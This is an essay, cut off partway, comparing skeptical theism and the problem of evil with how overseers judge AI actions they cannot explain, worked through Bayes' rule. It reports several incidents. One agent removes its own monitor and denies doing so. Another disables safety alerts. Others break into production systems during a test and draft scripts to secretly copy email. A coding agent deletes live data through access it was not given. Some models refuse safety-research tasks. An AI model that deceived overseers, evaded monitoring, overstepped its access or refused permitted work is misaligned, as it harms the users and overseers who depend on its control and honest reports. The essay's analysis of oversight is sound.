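# How judging a perfectly good God differs from judging an AI of uncertain alignment

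## Unexplained evil and unexplained AI actions

The problem of evil is the question of whether the suffering in the world counts against the existence of God, where "God" means a being of unlimited power and knowledge and perfect goodness. Skeptical theism is a family of answers which hold that humans are badly placed to predict or recognise the reasons such a God would have for permitting an evil, and that arguments from evil therefore lose much of their force, perhaps all of it. People who supervise artificial intelligence face a similar question. When a system does something that looks harmful or pointless, and competent people search for a good reason and find none, they have to decide how much they can infer about the system from that failure. They could reason as the skeptical theist does, that an agent that knows more than they do may have reasons they cannot see.

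William Rowe, an American philosopher of religion, gave the theistic debate its standard example. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a remote forest and starts a fire, which traps a fawn and burns it badly. The fawn lies in agony for days before it dies, and nobody is there to help it or to learn anything from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* notes that Rowe invented the fawn but took it to stand for something that happens often in nature.

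The AI example is a real incident from October 2026. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks without a person directing each step) was copying code from another project at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It removed the tool that monitored its own activity, then told the programmer it had not. The tool was meant to catch models acting against people's instructions. According to a Lithuanian news report, tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, OpenAI had no convincing explanation yet for this or a similar incident three days earlier. It was still trying to establish whether its models had followed instructions too eagerly or had some tendency to avoid oversight.

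### Rowe's argument and the noseeum inference

Rowe published his argument in 1979 in *The Problem of Evil and Some Varieties of Atheism*. The argument has two premises, which commentators call the factual premise and the theological premise.

- Factual premise: there is some intense suffering that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented without giving up a greater good or letting in something just as bad.
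- Theological premise: an all-knowing, wholly good being would prevent any intense suffering it could, unless doing so meant giving up a greater good or letting in something just as bad.
- Conclusion: no being is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good.

Suffering that fits the factual premise is gratuitous evil, meaning that permitting it serves no greater good and prevents nothing as bad. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most theists accept the theological premise, since it is hard to say why God would permit a particular horror if he could get what he wants without it. The main dissenters are the "open theists", who think that God does not know in advance what free creatures will do and therefore risks gratuitous evil. But most of the debate is about the factual premise.

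Nobody can support that premise by directly observing that an evil is gratuitous. We observe the suffering and fail to find a justification for it, and Rowe has to infer from that failure that no justification exists. In later papers he stated this inference more carefully and added a real case beside the fawn, that of a five-year-old girl in Flint, Michigan, whom her mother's boyfriend beat, raped and strangled on New Year's Day 1986. He argued that no good we know of would justify God in permitting either event. He counted as known any good we can conceive of and recognise as good in itself, including goods that may never have occurred, such as eternal bliss after death. For each such good, he held that either an all-powerful being could have had it without the suffering, or it would not be enough to justify the suffering. He concluded that probably no good at all justifies God in permitting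 these evils.

He did not think he had proved it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted that some familiar good might depend on the fawn's suffering in a way nobody has noticed, or that there might be goods nobody has thought of. He claimed only to have rational grounds for believing it, and those grounds rest on a single step, from "we see no good reason" to "there is no good reason". Stephen Wykstra, the philosopher who revived skeptical theism in the 1980s, named this step the noseeum inference, after a biting insect too small to see.

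An engineer investigating the missing monitor may well reason in the same way. She reads the task, the instructions and the code, finds no reason for removing the monitor, and concludes that there was none. Noseeum inferences are common, and many are good, as when you look in the fridge, see no milk, and conclude that you are out. The dispute is over what separates the good ones from the bad ones.

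### CORNEA and the dropped needle

In 1984 Wykstra proposed a test he named CORNEA, for "Condition Of ReasoNable Epistemic Access". Under this test, someone is entitled to say that it appears that *p*, based on what she has seen, only if she can reasonably believe that her situation would probably differ in a way she could notice if *p* were false, given her faculties and how she has used them. For a noseeum inference, this means that not seeing a reason supports believing there is none only if we would probably see a reason if there were one.

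*Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, by Wykstra and Perrine, goes step by step through Wykstra's example of a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, picks it up, looks at it closely and gets ready to use it. When the patient protests, the doctor reasons that he sees no viruses on the needle, so there appear to be none, so there probably are none. Wykstra thinks the first step, from "I see none" to "there appear to be none", is already a mistake, because the needle would look the same if it were covered in viruses. Looking harder would not help, because human eyes cannot detect viruses. The same doctor could glance at a bare steel tray and conclude that there is no needle on it, because he would see one if it were there.

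To apply the test to the fawn, we ask whether we would probably recognise the good that justified God in permitting its suffering, if there were one. Wykstra thinks we would not, because God's understanding would exceed ours much as parents' understanding exceeds that of their very young infants. If he is right, our failure to find a justification is about what we should expect whether or not one exists, and Rowe is in the doctor's position. Wykstra's critics, including Rowe, have mostly accepted the test and argued that the case of the fawn passes it.

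CORNEA gives only a necessary condition, so evidence that passes may still be weak. It also governs only what Wykstra and Perrine call "levering evidence", which is strong enough to move a reasonable person from suspended judgement to outright belief, or roughly from a probability of 0.5 to 0.99. Much weaker evidence can still count for something. Perrine and Wykstra (2017), in *Skeptical Theism*, say that a skeptical theist can accept that some features of evil make God's existence somewhat less probable, though they acknowledge that other skeptical theists have taken a stronger line. The concession does little harm to the theist's position, but it matters more to an overseer, who may have good reason to act at a probability well below 0.99.

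Justin McBrayer objected that CORNEA rules out ordinary induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates the worry with a child at day care who has slept at nap time every day for three months. The parent reasonably infers that the child will sleep today. But if today happened to be the exception, the last three months would have been the same, so the parent's evidence would look no different and the inference would fail the test. Wykstra and Perrine answer that the "would" in CORNEA expresses a conditional probability, so the evidence must have a probability of less than one half if the belief is false. On that reading the child is less of a problem, because a child who is awake today is more likely to be a poor sleeper in general, and poor sleepers seldom nap every day for three months. Philosophers still argue over whether this fully answers the objection,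 but it does make CORNEA a claim about probabilities, which can be compared with other ways of measuring evidence.

### Bergmann's theses

Rowe's later version of the argument relied on sampling rather than on appearances. He argued that none of the many goods we have looked at justifies God in permitting the fawn's suffering, so probably no good does. People learn that iron sinks by the same kind of inference, and it seems to avoid the objection Wykstra made with his doctor example.

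Michael Bergmann, building on William Alston, replies that a sample supports a generalisation only if we have reason to think the sample is representative. For example, someone who has handled only graphite should not conclude that all carbon is soft, especially if she doesn't know whether carbon comes in other forms. Bergmann applies this point in three theses.

- ST1: we have no good reason to regard the possible goods known to us as representative of all the possible goods there are.
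- ST2: we have no good reason to regard the possible evils known to us as representative of all the possible evils there are.
- ST3: we have no good reason to regard the known connections between possible goods and the permitting of possible evils as representative of all such connections.

"Representative" here concerns one property, the power to justify God in permitting an evil. The connections in ST3 are entailments. A good is connected with an evil if the good could not exist unless God permitted the evil. Forgiveness is an example, since there is nothing to forgive unless someone has done wrong. Bergmann suspects that there may be many more such connections than anyone has noticed.

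The case for ST1 is that we lack the usual reasons to trust a sample. The goods we know of were not drawn at random from the set of all goods, and we don't know what share of that set they make up. ST3 lets Bergmann challenge Rowe's starting point as well as his generalisation, because a familiar good may justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering through a link we have missed. Similarly, overseers may know every goal that an AI's task is supposed to serve and still fail to see that an odd-looking step served one of them.

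Bergmann says only that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative, which is a weaker claim than that they are unrepresentative. Wykstra, by contrast, predicts that if God exists, our searches for his reasons will often fail. Bergmann's theses contain no such prediction. This difference affects any calculation, because a person who relied on Bergmann's theses alone could not say whether hidden reasons are likely.

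### Neither a theodicy nor a defence of God's goodness

A theodicy is an account of the reasons that actually justify God in permitting evil. In John Hick's well-known theodicy, God permits suffering because people can develop courage, love and other virtues only in a world with real dangers and real failures. A "defence" is more modest and offers reasons God might have, whether or not they are the true ones. Skeptical theists offer neither. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they often agree with Rowe that nobody can say what the fawn's suffering is for, but they dispute what he infers from this.

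Someone who looked into the removed monitor and found that it was corrupting the build would have the AI equivalent of a theodicy. Someone who said that the agent may well have had a reason beyond our understanding would have the equivalent of skeptical theism. But an AI's action can have a cause that everyone understands and still be bad. In the incident three days earlier, another OpenAI agent took instructions not to send messages through a workplace chat app as permission to switch off alerts meant for the company's safety team. A perfectly good and all-knowing God, by contrast, would act only for reasons that justify the action, so learning God's reason would mean learning the justification.

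Skeptical theism also doesn't require belief in God. Perrine and Wykstra state its core as two conditional claims. The first is that if God exists, then very probably the gap between God and human beings is wide enough that, for many evils, we should not expect to grasp God's purposes in allowing them. The second is that if this is so, several important arguments from evil fail. An atheist can accept both claims and remain an atheist for other reasons, and a theist can reject both. Perrine and Wykstra even call the label "skeptical theism" a misnomer.

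Skeptical theism therefore provides no argument that God is good. Both sides of the debate define God as good, and the open question is whether such a being exists. An AI system is already known to exist, and people want to find out whether it is good. Applied to AI, the skeptical theist's conditional becomes something like "if this system is good and much better informed than we are, we should not expect to follow all its reasons". That may be true of some systems, but it doesn't help people decide whether a particular system is good and much better informed than they are.

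### What overseers do, and why alignment is in doubt

An overseer is a person or institution that judges an AI's actions and can allow, stop or correct them. Examples include an engineer approving an agent's changes to a code base, a safety team reading alerts, and a regulator deciding whether a model may go on sale. This work is called oversight, and its failure is called "loss of control". In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

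Overseers can fail to understand an AI's actions for fairly ordinary reasons. Several of these were present in an accident at PocketOS, an American company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* retells it from the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. A coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for trials. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live data. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to object. The agent had found an access route that was unrelated to its task and allowed it to delete the volume. Crane did not know that the hosting provider kept his backups in the same volume, so he misjudged the stakes as badly as the agent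 did. The most recent backup he could recover was three months old.

Nothing in that story suggests hostile aims. The AI seems to have made a mistake, which an aligned AI can do. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its overseers and the people it affects would endorse on reflection, and misaligned otherwise. It can pursue the right thing while holding a false belief about which volume it is deleting. An all-knowing God cannot make that kind of mistake, so if we see no reason for an evil, either God has a reason we have missed or there is no such God. When an AI does something its overseers cannot explain, it may have had a good reason, made a mistake, or pursued something they would not endorse.

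The last possibility deserves attention partly because developers train a model on data and feedback instead of writing its aims into it line by line, and they must find out afterwards what it has learned to pursue. They also can't assume that an intelligent model will have good aims. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known illustration is a machine that turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. He added that systems with very different goals would tend to want some of the same things along the way, especially resources.

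Danaher sets out this argument in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* and compares it with the debate about God, although he discusses the opposite inference, from an AI's good behaviour to its good intentions. He is not wholly persuaded that intelligence and benevolence are independent. He suggests that if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being might be more likely to discover them and act on them, and he notes that Richard Swinburne has argued that omniscience may bring perfect goodness with it. If so, that would be some reason to trust an omniscient being, but much less reason to trust an AI with limited knowledge, such as a coding agent that had not read the hosting provider's manual.

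The recent conduct of AI agents gives a more direct reason for doubt than Bostrom's argument does. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents looked for the answers outside the test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. In a later incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. In statements quoted by the Hindustan Times, OpenAI said its best guess was that the behaviour came from training the models to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads), and admitted that it was uncertain. That guess may well be correct, but it falls far short of knowing what the agent was pursuing.

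### Bayes' rule in odds form

Both debates turn on how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it helps to have an exact way of saying so. Let *H* be a hypothesis, *E* some evidence and ¬*H* the denial of *H*. The odds on *H* are the probability that *H* is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule in its usual form gives the probability of *H* after the evidence as Pr(*E* | *H*) × Pr(*H*) / Pr(*E*), where the upright bar means "supposing that". The same formula holds for ¬*H*. Dividing one by the other removes Pr(*E*) and leaves

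Pr(*H* | *E*) / Pr(¬*H* | *E*) = [Pr(*H*) / Pr(¬*H*)] × [Pr(*E* | *H*) / Pr(*E* | ¬*H*)].

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If the odds are *a* to *b*, the probability is *a* divided by *a* + *b*.

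This card example, which Wykstra and Perrine adapt from the philosopher Elliott Sober, illustrates the rule. You are about to receive a card from a full deck and want to know whether it is the jack of hearts. The probability is 1 in 52, so the odds are 1 to 51. The dealer carelessly lets you see that the card is red. The probability of red is 1 if the card is the jack of hearts and 25/51 if it is not, because 25 of the other 51 cards are red. The likelihood ratio is therefore 51/25, or 2.04. Multiplying the original odds of 1/51 by this ratio gives new odds of 1 to 25, a probability of 1 in 26.

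Seeing red has doubled the probability that the card is the jack of hearts, but it is still almost certainly another card. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis is different from how probable the hypothesis ends up, and people who argue about God or about AI often confuse the two. The probability of seeing red if the card is not the jack of hearts is about 0.49, just under CORNEA's limit of one half, so the evidence passes that test but comes nowhere near justifying belief that the card is the jack. By contrast, a clean needle and a contaminated one are equally sure to look clean to the doctor, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his inspection gives him no evidence either way.

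For an unexplained action, the evidence is that careful people looked for a good reason and found none. The likelihood ratio for misalignment is the probability of that result if the system is misaligned, divided by its probability if the system is aligned. The second probability includes both blunders by a well-meaning system and good reasons that nobody found, so a single strange action is weaker evidence of misalignment if aligned systems are more error-prone. Further evidence multiplies the odds again by a new ratio, which must take the earlier evidence into account. The starting odds in the card example come from counting a deck, but those for God or an AI system have to come from another source.

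## What is assumed about the agent before it acts

Theists and overseers applying Bayes' rule start with odds on different hypotheses. God is good by definition, so Pr(good | exists) = 1 and the unknown is Pr(exists), whereas for an AI system Pr(exists) = 1 and the unknown is Pr(aligned). An unexplained evil may therefore lower the probability that God exists, but not the probability that God is good if he exists. An unexplained action by an AI can only count against its character or its competence. Mistakes also have different consequences. A mistaken theist trusts a being that doesn't exist, while a mistaken overseer may have given a misaligned system access to a company's files.

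Someone judging God or an AI can define the agent as good, assign its goodness a high prior on independent grounds, or merely assume it. People tend to confuse these approaches, although they give very different amounts of support.

### Goodness by definition

The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig holds that God is good by definition, so Christians do not infer God's goodness from the good things in the world. The British philosopher Stephen Law (2024) discusses this view in *Philosophers on God*.

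Craig may be right about what the word "God" means, but a definition can't show that anything fits it. Knowing that every widow has lost a spouse doesn't tell you whether the woman next door is a widow. If somebody proved that the universe has a creator, we would still have to ask whether that creator's character fits Craig's definition of God. We would then be in much the same position as the engineer investigating the missing monitor.

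Unlike God, an AI can't be assumed to be good by definition. Gregory Kaebnick shows this in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* using Plato's Euthyphro dilemma, the question of whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Many believers reject both options. They think God and goodness are the same thing described in two ways, so no one can conceive of God choosing something bad. Kaebnick then puts AI in God's place, partly in response to a founder of AGI House, a group home for AI developers, who had said that AI "displaces God". The dilemma is then no longer puzzling, because nothing would become good because an AI chose it, and anyone can imagine an AI choosing something bad.

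People can still try to build goodness into the definition of a word such as "superintelligent". Danaher mentions critics of AI risk who object to a familiar scenario in which a machine told to maximise human pleasure connects everyone to a drip of pleasure-inducing chemicals. They say a machine that did this would have misunderstood so much that it would not count as superintelligent. Even if we accept their use of the word, overseers would still need to find out whether a particular machine was superintelligent in this demanding sense or merely very good at achieving its goals.

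Philosophers of religion also disagree about what perfect goodness requires. Mark Murphy argues that humans must follow the familiar morality of promoting welfare, but that God has no binding reason to do so. Swinburne (2023), in *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"*, replies that the same general principles apply to God and to humans, but apply differently to beings with different power, knowledge and freedom. If Murphy is right, a perfectly good God could have no duty to spare the fawn, and Rowe's theological premise fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this answer fits poorly with skeptical theism, whose defenders usually assume that God needs a reason for permitting our suffering. The overseer of an AI system cannot use Murphy's answer, because a system with admirable standards of its own but no concern for people would still be misaligned.

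### Independent grounds for a high prior

A theist who wants more than a definition can look for evidence of God that does not depend on explaining evil. Theists have traditionally looked to natural theology, which tries to establish God's existence and nature by reason and observation. In *God's Moral Goodness*, Richard Swinburne (2022) describes two ways philosophers have done this. Anselm, in the eleventh century, argued that a perfect being must exist and then worked out its attributes from its perfection. Swinburne doubts that this approach will ever lead to an evident conclusion, and prefers to argue from very general features of the world, as Thomas Aquinas did.

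Swinburne derives God's goodness from two of God's other attributes. An all-knowing being knows which actions are best, and a perfectly free being has no craving or outside pressure to pull it away from what it sees to be best, so a being that is both will always do what is best. If this argument works, the theist has to establish only that there is an all-knowing and perfectly free creator. A critic can deny that there are moral truths for such a being to know, or that seeing an action to be best is enough to make anyone want to do it. The same disagreement about motivation turns up in the debate about AI.

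Religious experience is another possible ground. Many people report having felt the presence of a loving God, and such reports support theism to the extent that they would be less likely if there were no God. Law replies that the reports conflict, and that an evil god might well appear to several peoples in turn, perform real miracles for each, and leave them to fight over their differences.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that belief in God can be reasonable without any argument. Most of us believe that we had breakfast, or that other people have minds, without inferring it from anything else, and Plantinga calls beliefs of this kind "properly basic". He argues that if God exists, God has probably given people a faculty that produces belief in him in suitable circumstances, such as when they look at the night sky. Law (2010), in *The evil-god challenge*, allows that being properly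 basic may make a belief more reasonable. But Plantinga's claim about this faculty applies only if God exists, so it gives little help to someone who is undecided about that.

An overseer has even less reason to rely on an immediate sense that a system means well. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot may seem trustworthy simply because training rewarded answers people liked.

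In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the sceptic Philo imagines a creature of very limited intelligence who has never seen the world but has been assured that a good, wise and powerful being made it. The creature would be surprised to find so much misery. But if its belief rested on a solid argument, it would keep that belief, because it knows how little it understands and can accept that there may be explanations it will never grasp. Without the assurance, the creature would have to work out the maker's character from what it sees, and its ignorance would give it no reason to conclude that the maker is good. Philo says it must draw its conclusion "from what he knows, not from what he is ignorant of".

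Suppose one person has independent grounds that put the odds on God at 99 to 1, another starts at 1 to 1, and the world's evils are ten times as probable without God as with him. Given those evils, the first person's odds fall to 99 to 10, a probability of about 0.91, and the second person's fall to 1 to 10, or about 0.09. If skeptical theism is right and complete, the evils are equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the two people stay at 0.99 and 0.5. Skeptical theism then protects the confidence each person already had, but it gives the second person no reason to move above 0.5.

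Likewise, an argument from hidden reasons can protect an overseer's trust in an AI system only if the overseer already has good grounds for that trust.

Assuming that an agent is good looks the same as having a high prior that it is good until evidence arrives. Someone who assumes goodness gives it a probability of 1 and its denial a probability of 0, and Bayes' rule leaves both unchanged however bad the evidence is, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. A believer may defend this as faith, but an engineer who reasoned this way about a coding agent would have no use for alerts, because no alert could change her mind. Nor could evidence change the mind of an engineer who was certain that every model is treacherous.

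### Could conduct alone show that a creator is good?

If independent grounds are weak, perhaps a good record could replace them. Law's evil-god challenge casts doubt on this. He asks why it should be much more reasonable to believe in an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good god than in an equally powerful and knowing god that is perfectly evil. Nearly everyone dismisses the evil god, usually because the world contains too much love, laughter and beauty to be its work. Law thinks this is a good reason, but asks why the world's suffering is not an equally good reason to dismiss the good god.

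A defender of the evil god could adapt the theist's replies. In Law's *A New Problem of Evil*, the evil god gives people free will because only free people can be truly wicked, and accepts that some kindness will result. It gives us children to love so that we suffer when they die. If these explanations seem contrived, the defender can appeal to skeptical theism and say that we cannot understand the evil god's reasons for permitting good things such as rainbows.

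To compare a good god with an evil one, we need the ratio between the probability of our world if the creator is good and its probability if the creator is evil. If unknown reasons can account equally well for anything either god permits, the ratio is about 1 and the state of the world favours neither. Law thinks that if we don't allow unknown reasons, the state of the world rules out both. Either way, it doesn't show that the creator is good. The best-known arguments for a creator don't show this either because, as Law points out, arguments for a first cause or a designer don't establish its moral character. Capability benchmarks for AI have the same limitation. An overseer can learn a good deal from a high score in mathematics or programming about what a system can do, but very little about what it will use its abilities for.

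Law claims only a rough symmetry. The doctrine of original sin, which traces evil to the disobedience of Adam and Eve, has no obvious counterpart, though Law thinks the doctrine is too implausible to make much difference. A theist might also say that the world contains more good than evil. Law doubts that anyone can measure this, and adds that even a small amount of truly pointless suffering would rule out a good god.

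Swinburne's argument is a more serious problem for the evil-god challenge. If complete knowledge and perfect freedom guarantee goodness, an all-knowing and perfectly free evil god is impossible. Law answers that even if an evil god turns out to be incoherent, we can still ask whether the good in the world would have been enough to rule one out. That is a fair answer to someone who rejects the evil god because the world contains good things such as rainbows. It has less force against a theist who rejects it on Swinburne's grounds, but this theist is no longer judging the creator by its conduct and has returned to an independent argument about its nature.

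Hume had reached a similar result without appealing to an evil god. His character Philo lists four hypotheses about the first causes of the universe: they are perfectly good, they are perfectly malicious, some are good and some malicious and they oppose each other, or they are neither good nor malicious. Philo says that a mixture of good and bad in the world can never prove either of the first two, and that the regularity of nature's laws counts against the third. He concludes that the fourth is by far the most probable.

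The challenge applies only partly to AI. Law's two gods have unlimited knowledge and power, so either could produce any record of conduct it liked. Present AI systems have limits, and their overseers can set them tasks and compare the results with known answers. Overseers also have evidence besides the system's conduct, such as records of how a developer trained it. But as Danaher observes, the whole of creation would be evidence of its creator's character, whereas people see an AI only in the situations where they have used or tested it.

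### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard argument against trusting an AI system just because it knows far more than its overseers. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). He pictures intelligence and goals as orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. One of his examples is a brilliant machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

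The "almost" is needed because a very simple system may have no room for very complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The claim also depends on Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates it with a character from Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher. The character cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and argues only that the man could still be very intelligent by this definition.

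For the same reason, Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if we discovered objective moral truths that motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent might be excellent at planning but lack whatever other ability it needs to understand these truths. Or it might understand them but have other desires strong enough to override that motivation.

Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, it is easier to defend the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Kant's followers disagree and expect greater knowledge to change what a rational being wants. The philosopher Tim Mulgan takes their side seriously in *What might superintelligences value?* Every rational agent has a use for knowledge, whatever its goals. Superintelligent machines trying to understand the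 universe completely might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and this discovery might change their goals until they all wanted the same things.

Mulgan does not find this reassuring, because the values on which superior minds agreed might not include concern for us. The machines might discover a God to whom human beings are irrelevant. He adds that a reliably friendly machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and to suffer. That would make it a rational agent, and so it might reason its way to inhuman values. Our efforts to make it friendly could then leave us worse off. This is speculative, but it shows that "more knowledge brings better values" and "more knowledge makes a system safer for people" are separate claims. Murphy similarly separates God's goodness from human welfare.

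Swinburne's argument, which Danaher cites with some sympathy, threatens Bostrom's thesis less than it first appears to. It assumes an agent with perfect freedom as well as complete knowledge, and perfect freedom excludes the overriding desires that Bostrom says an intelligent agent might have. Someone could therefore accept both Swinburne's argument about God and Bostrom's thesis about machines. Training gives a model tendencies it didn't choose, and nobody has a reason to think these will give way whenever the model recognises that something else would be better.

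The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, not about how many of the systems that companies actually build will have bad goals. Most possible arrangements of metal and rubber are not working bicycles, but factories make working bicycles every day. To form a prior from Bostrom's thesis, an overseer also needs to know something about how systems get their goals.

### Deep atheism

Some writers on AI nonetheless think distrust is the right place to start. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) uses the term "deep atheism" for an outlook he finds above all in Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI. Carlsmith says in a later essay that he shares many of its elements.

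Ordinary atheism, which Carlsmith calls shallow, denies that a perfect God exists. Deep atheism extends the same distrust to nature and to intelligence. Carlsmith explains the connection through priors. If a perfect God were the source of everything, then anything real would be good in some way, and you could trust this even when you couldn't see how. Without such a God, something real may still be good, but there is no general reason to expect it to be. Yudkowsky applies this to minds as well. In his view, intelligence makes an agent better at steering the world, but the direction depends on whatever values it happens to have.

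Carlsmith illustrates the prior with a box of sand. Shaking the box could leave the sand in a vast number of arrangements, hardly any of which is a sandcastle. If good outcomes are like sandcastles, an arbitrary outcome probably won't be good. It probably won't be actively bad either, because that would also take a particular arrangement. Most likely it will be indifferent, which is the hypothesis Philo favoured about the universe. An indifferent AI could still do great harm, as Bostrom's paperclip machine does when it uses people up without ill will.

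Carlsmith admits that this argument is not rigorous, and it has at least two weaknesses. First, it depends on what you value. If any outcome without suffering is good, most arrangements of sand are good outcomes. Second, we have no agreed way to count the possibilities. Someone who divides belief evenly among Hume's four hypotheses gives perfect goodness a probability of 1/4, while someone who divides it evenly between "perfectly good" and "not perfectly good" gives it 1/2, even though they have the same information.

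Evidence can also overturn a prior of this sort quickly. Carlsmith notes that most arrangements of atoms are not cars, yet he can show you his car. The argument also applies less strongly to some minds than to others. Humans share a history that gave them broadly similar feelings about friendship, pain and love, so a person has some reason to trust strangers. Whether there is similar reason to trust an AI depends on how people made it.

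### What a prior for a trained system can rest on

Bostrom suggests three ways of predicting what an advanced system will want before it acts. The most obvious is to ask what its designers wanted and how good they are at getting it. A bridge inspector can rely on blueprints because engineers know how to turn a blueprint into a bridge. AI developers know less about how their methods produce a model's behavior. OpenAI, for example, could only offer a best guess about why one of its own agents had written scripts to copy email in secret. A developer's good intentions are some reason to expect a well-behaved model, but they would be a much stronger reason if developers could reliably give models the goals they intend.

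Bostrom's second suggestion is inheritance. A digital copy of a human brain might keep the motives of the person it came from, though he warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Today's language models are not copies of anyone, but they learn from enormous quantities of human writing, which is probably a reason to expect their motives to be closer to ours than a random point on Bostrom's graph would be. It is hard to say how much closer, because a system can learn to reproduce human moral reasoning without being motivated by it.

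He also points out that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. An agent with plans for the future usually has a reason to stay in existence and keep its present goals, since otherwise it may not be there to carry out the plans, or may no longer want to. This helps predict behaviour but is a poor guide to whether a system is aligned, because even a perfectly helpful assistant has some reason to keep running until it finishes its work.

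The best evidence an overseer is likely to have is the record of similar systems. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5) that were given simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company. Some of the work was safety research that would change the behaviour and autonomy of future models, and a model that wanted to protect itself or its successors could have sabotaged it, for example by slipping a subtle bug into a monitoring tool. None of the three sabotaged the research, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused certain safety tasks, citing worries about the direction of the research or about being involved in their own training. An open refusal is far better than secret sabotage because overseers can see it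 and respond, but they would want to understand why a model is reluctant to help with safety research.

The institute cautions that the models could still tell the safety scenarios apart from ordinary work when asked to, and that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Even so, the result should somewhat lower the probability we assign to deliberate sabotage by these models.

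An overseer of a newer model, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 that deleted PocketOS's data, could use this record to set her prior, as an insurer uses the records of similar drivers to set a new customer's premium. The record counts for less than it did for the models tested, because the newer model was trained differently and can do more. It also concerns sabotage and has hardly any bearing on accidents, so Jeremy Crane could not have used it to estimate how likely the agent was to delete the wrong volume. Evidence that goes into the prior cannot be counted again later, so if the institute's tests have already made the overseer more confident, she cannot also use them as new evidence when something goes wrong.

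Theists usually hold that God's goodness never changes, so an argument that established it once would apply to every evil, past or future. Overseers of an AI lack this advantage because a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools, and the grounds for trusting last month's version may not apply to the current one.

### Well-meaning but mistaken

An all-knowing, all-powerful God has no false beliefs and never fails at what he sets out to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* describes God on the usual conception as perfectly rational too, so he also never reasons badly from true beliefs. Theists who hold this conception therefore can't say that God meant well but made a mistake. Open theists come closest to saying so, because they believe God takes risks with free creatures and some of those risks turn out badly. But a bad outcome isn't a mistake on God's part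 if he knew exactly what risk he was taking.

Error becomes possible again once the creator is less than perfect. In Hume's *Dialogues*, Cleanthes proposes a benevolent maker who is far superior to us but finite, and who has to work within limits he cannot remove. Philo responds by describing a badly built house, full of noise, confusion and darkness, and always too hot or too cold. The architect may be right that moving any one door or window would make things worse. Philo says you would still blame him, because an architect with both skill and good intentions could have designed a better house overall. But you can't tell from the house alone which of the two he lacked. Similarly, an overseer who finds that an AI has deleted a database can't tell from the deletion alone whether the AI lacked skill or good intentions.

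Any AI system might therefore be well-meaning but mistaken, and it could be mistaken in several ways. The PocketOS agent seems to have had a false belief about what a volume contained. The OpenAI agent that switched off safety alerts seems to have misread an instruction about sending messages. A system might also understand the facts and its instructions but be wrong about what people would want in a case nobody had foreseen. This last kind of mistake is close to misalignment, but the two differ in how the system would respond to learning the truth. A well-meaning agent would leave the volume alone if it learned that it held a company's live data, while a misaligned agent might delete it anyway or wait until nobody was looking.

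The agent that removed its monitor is harder to interpret, because it then told the programmer that it had not. It may have made a second mistake by losing track of its own changes, or it may have been hiding what it had done.

The more capable a system is, the less plausible it is that a mistake explains its behavior on a given task. When a clumsy agent does something senseless, a mistake is the obvious explanation. If a system almost never makes mistakes on work of the same difficulty, a mistake is less likely, and the overseer has to take both a hidden good reason and a bad aim more seriously. Only an all-knowing and all-powerful being would have no chance of error. Companies tend to give their more capable systems harder work, and even those systems make mistakes on it.

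## How much one unexplained action shows

A beginner watching a chess grandmaster knows he is trying to win, but she can't say what most of his moves are for, and some will look to her like blunders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that you can know the good someone is pursuing without seeing how a particular step serves it. If the beginner called every puzzling move bad, she would usually be wrong.

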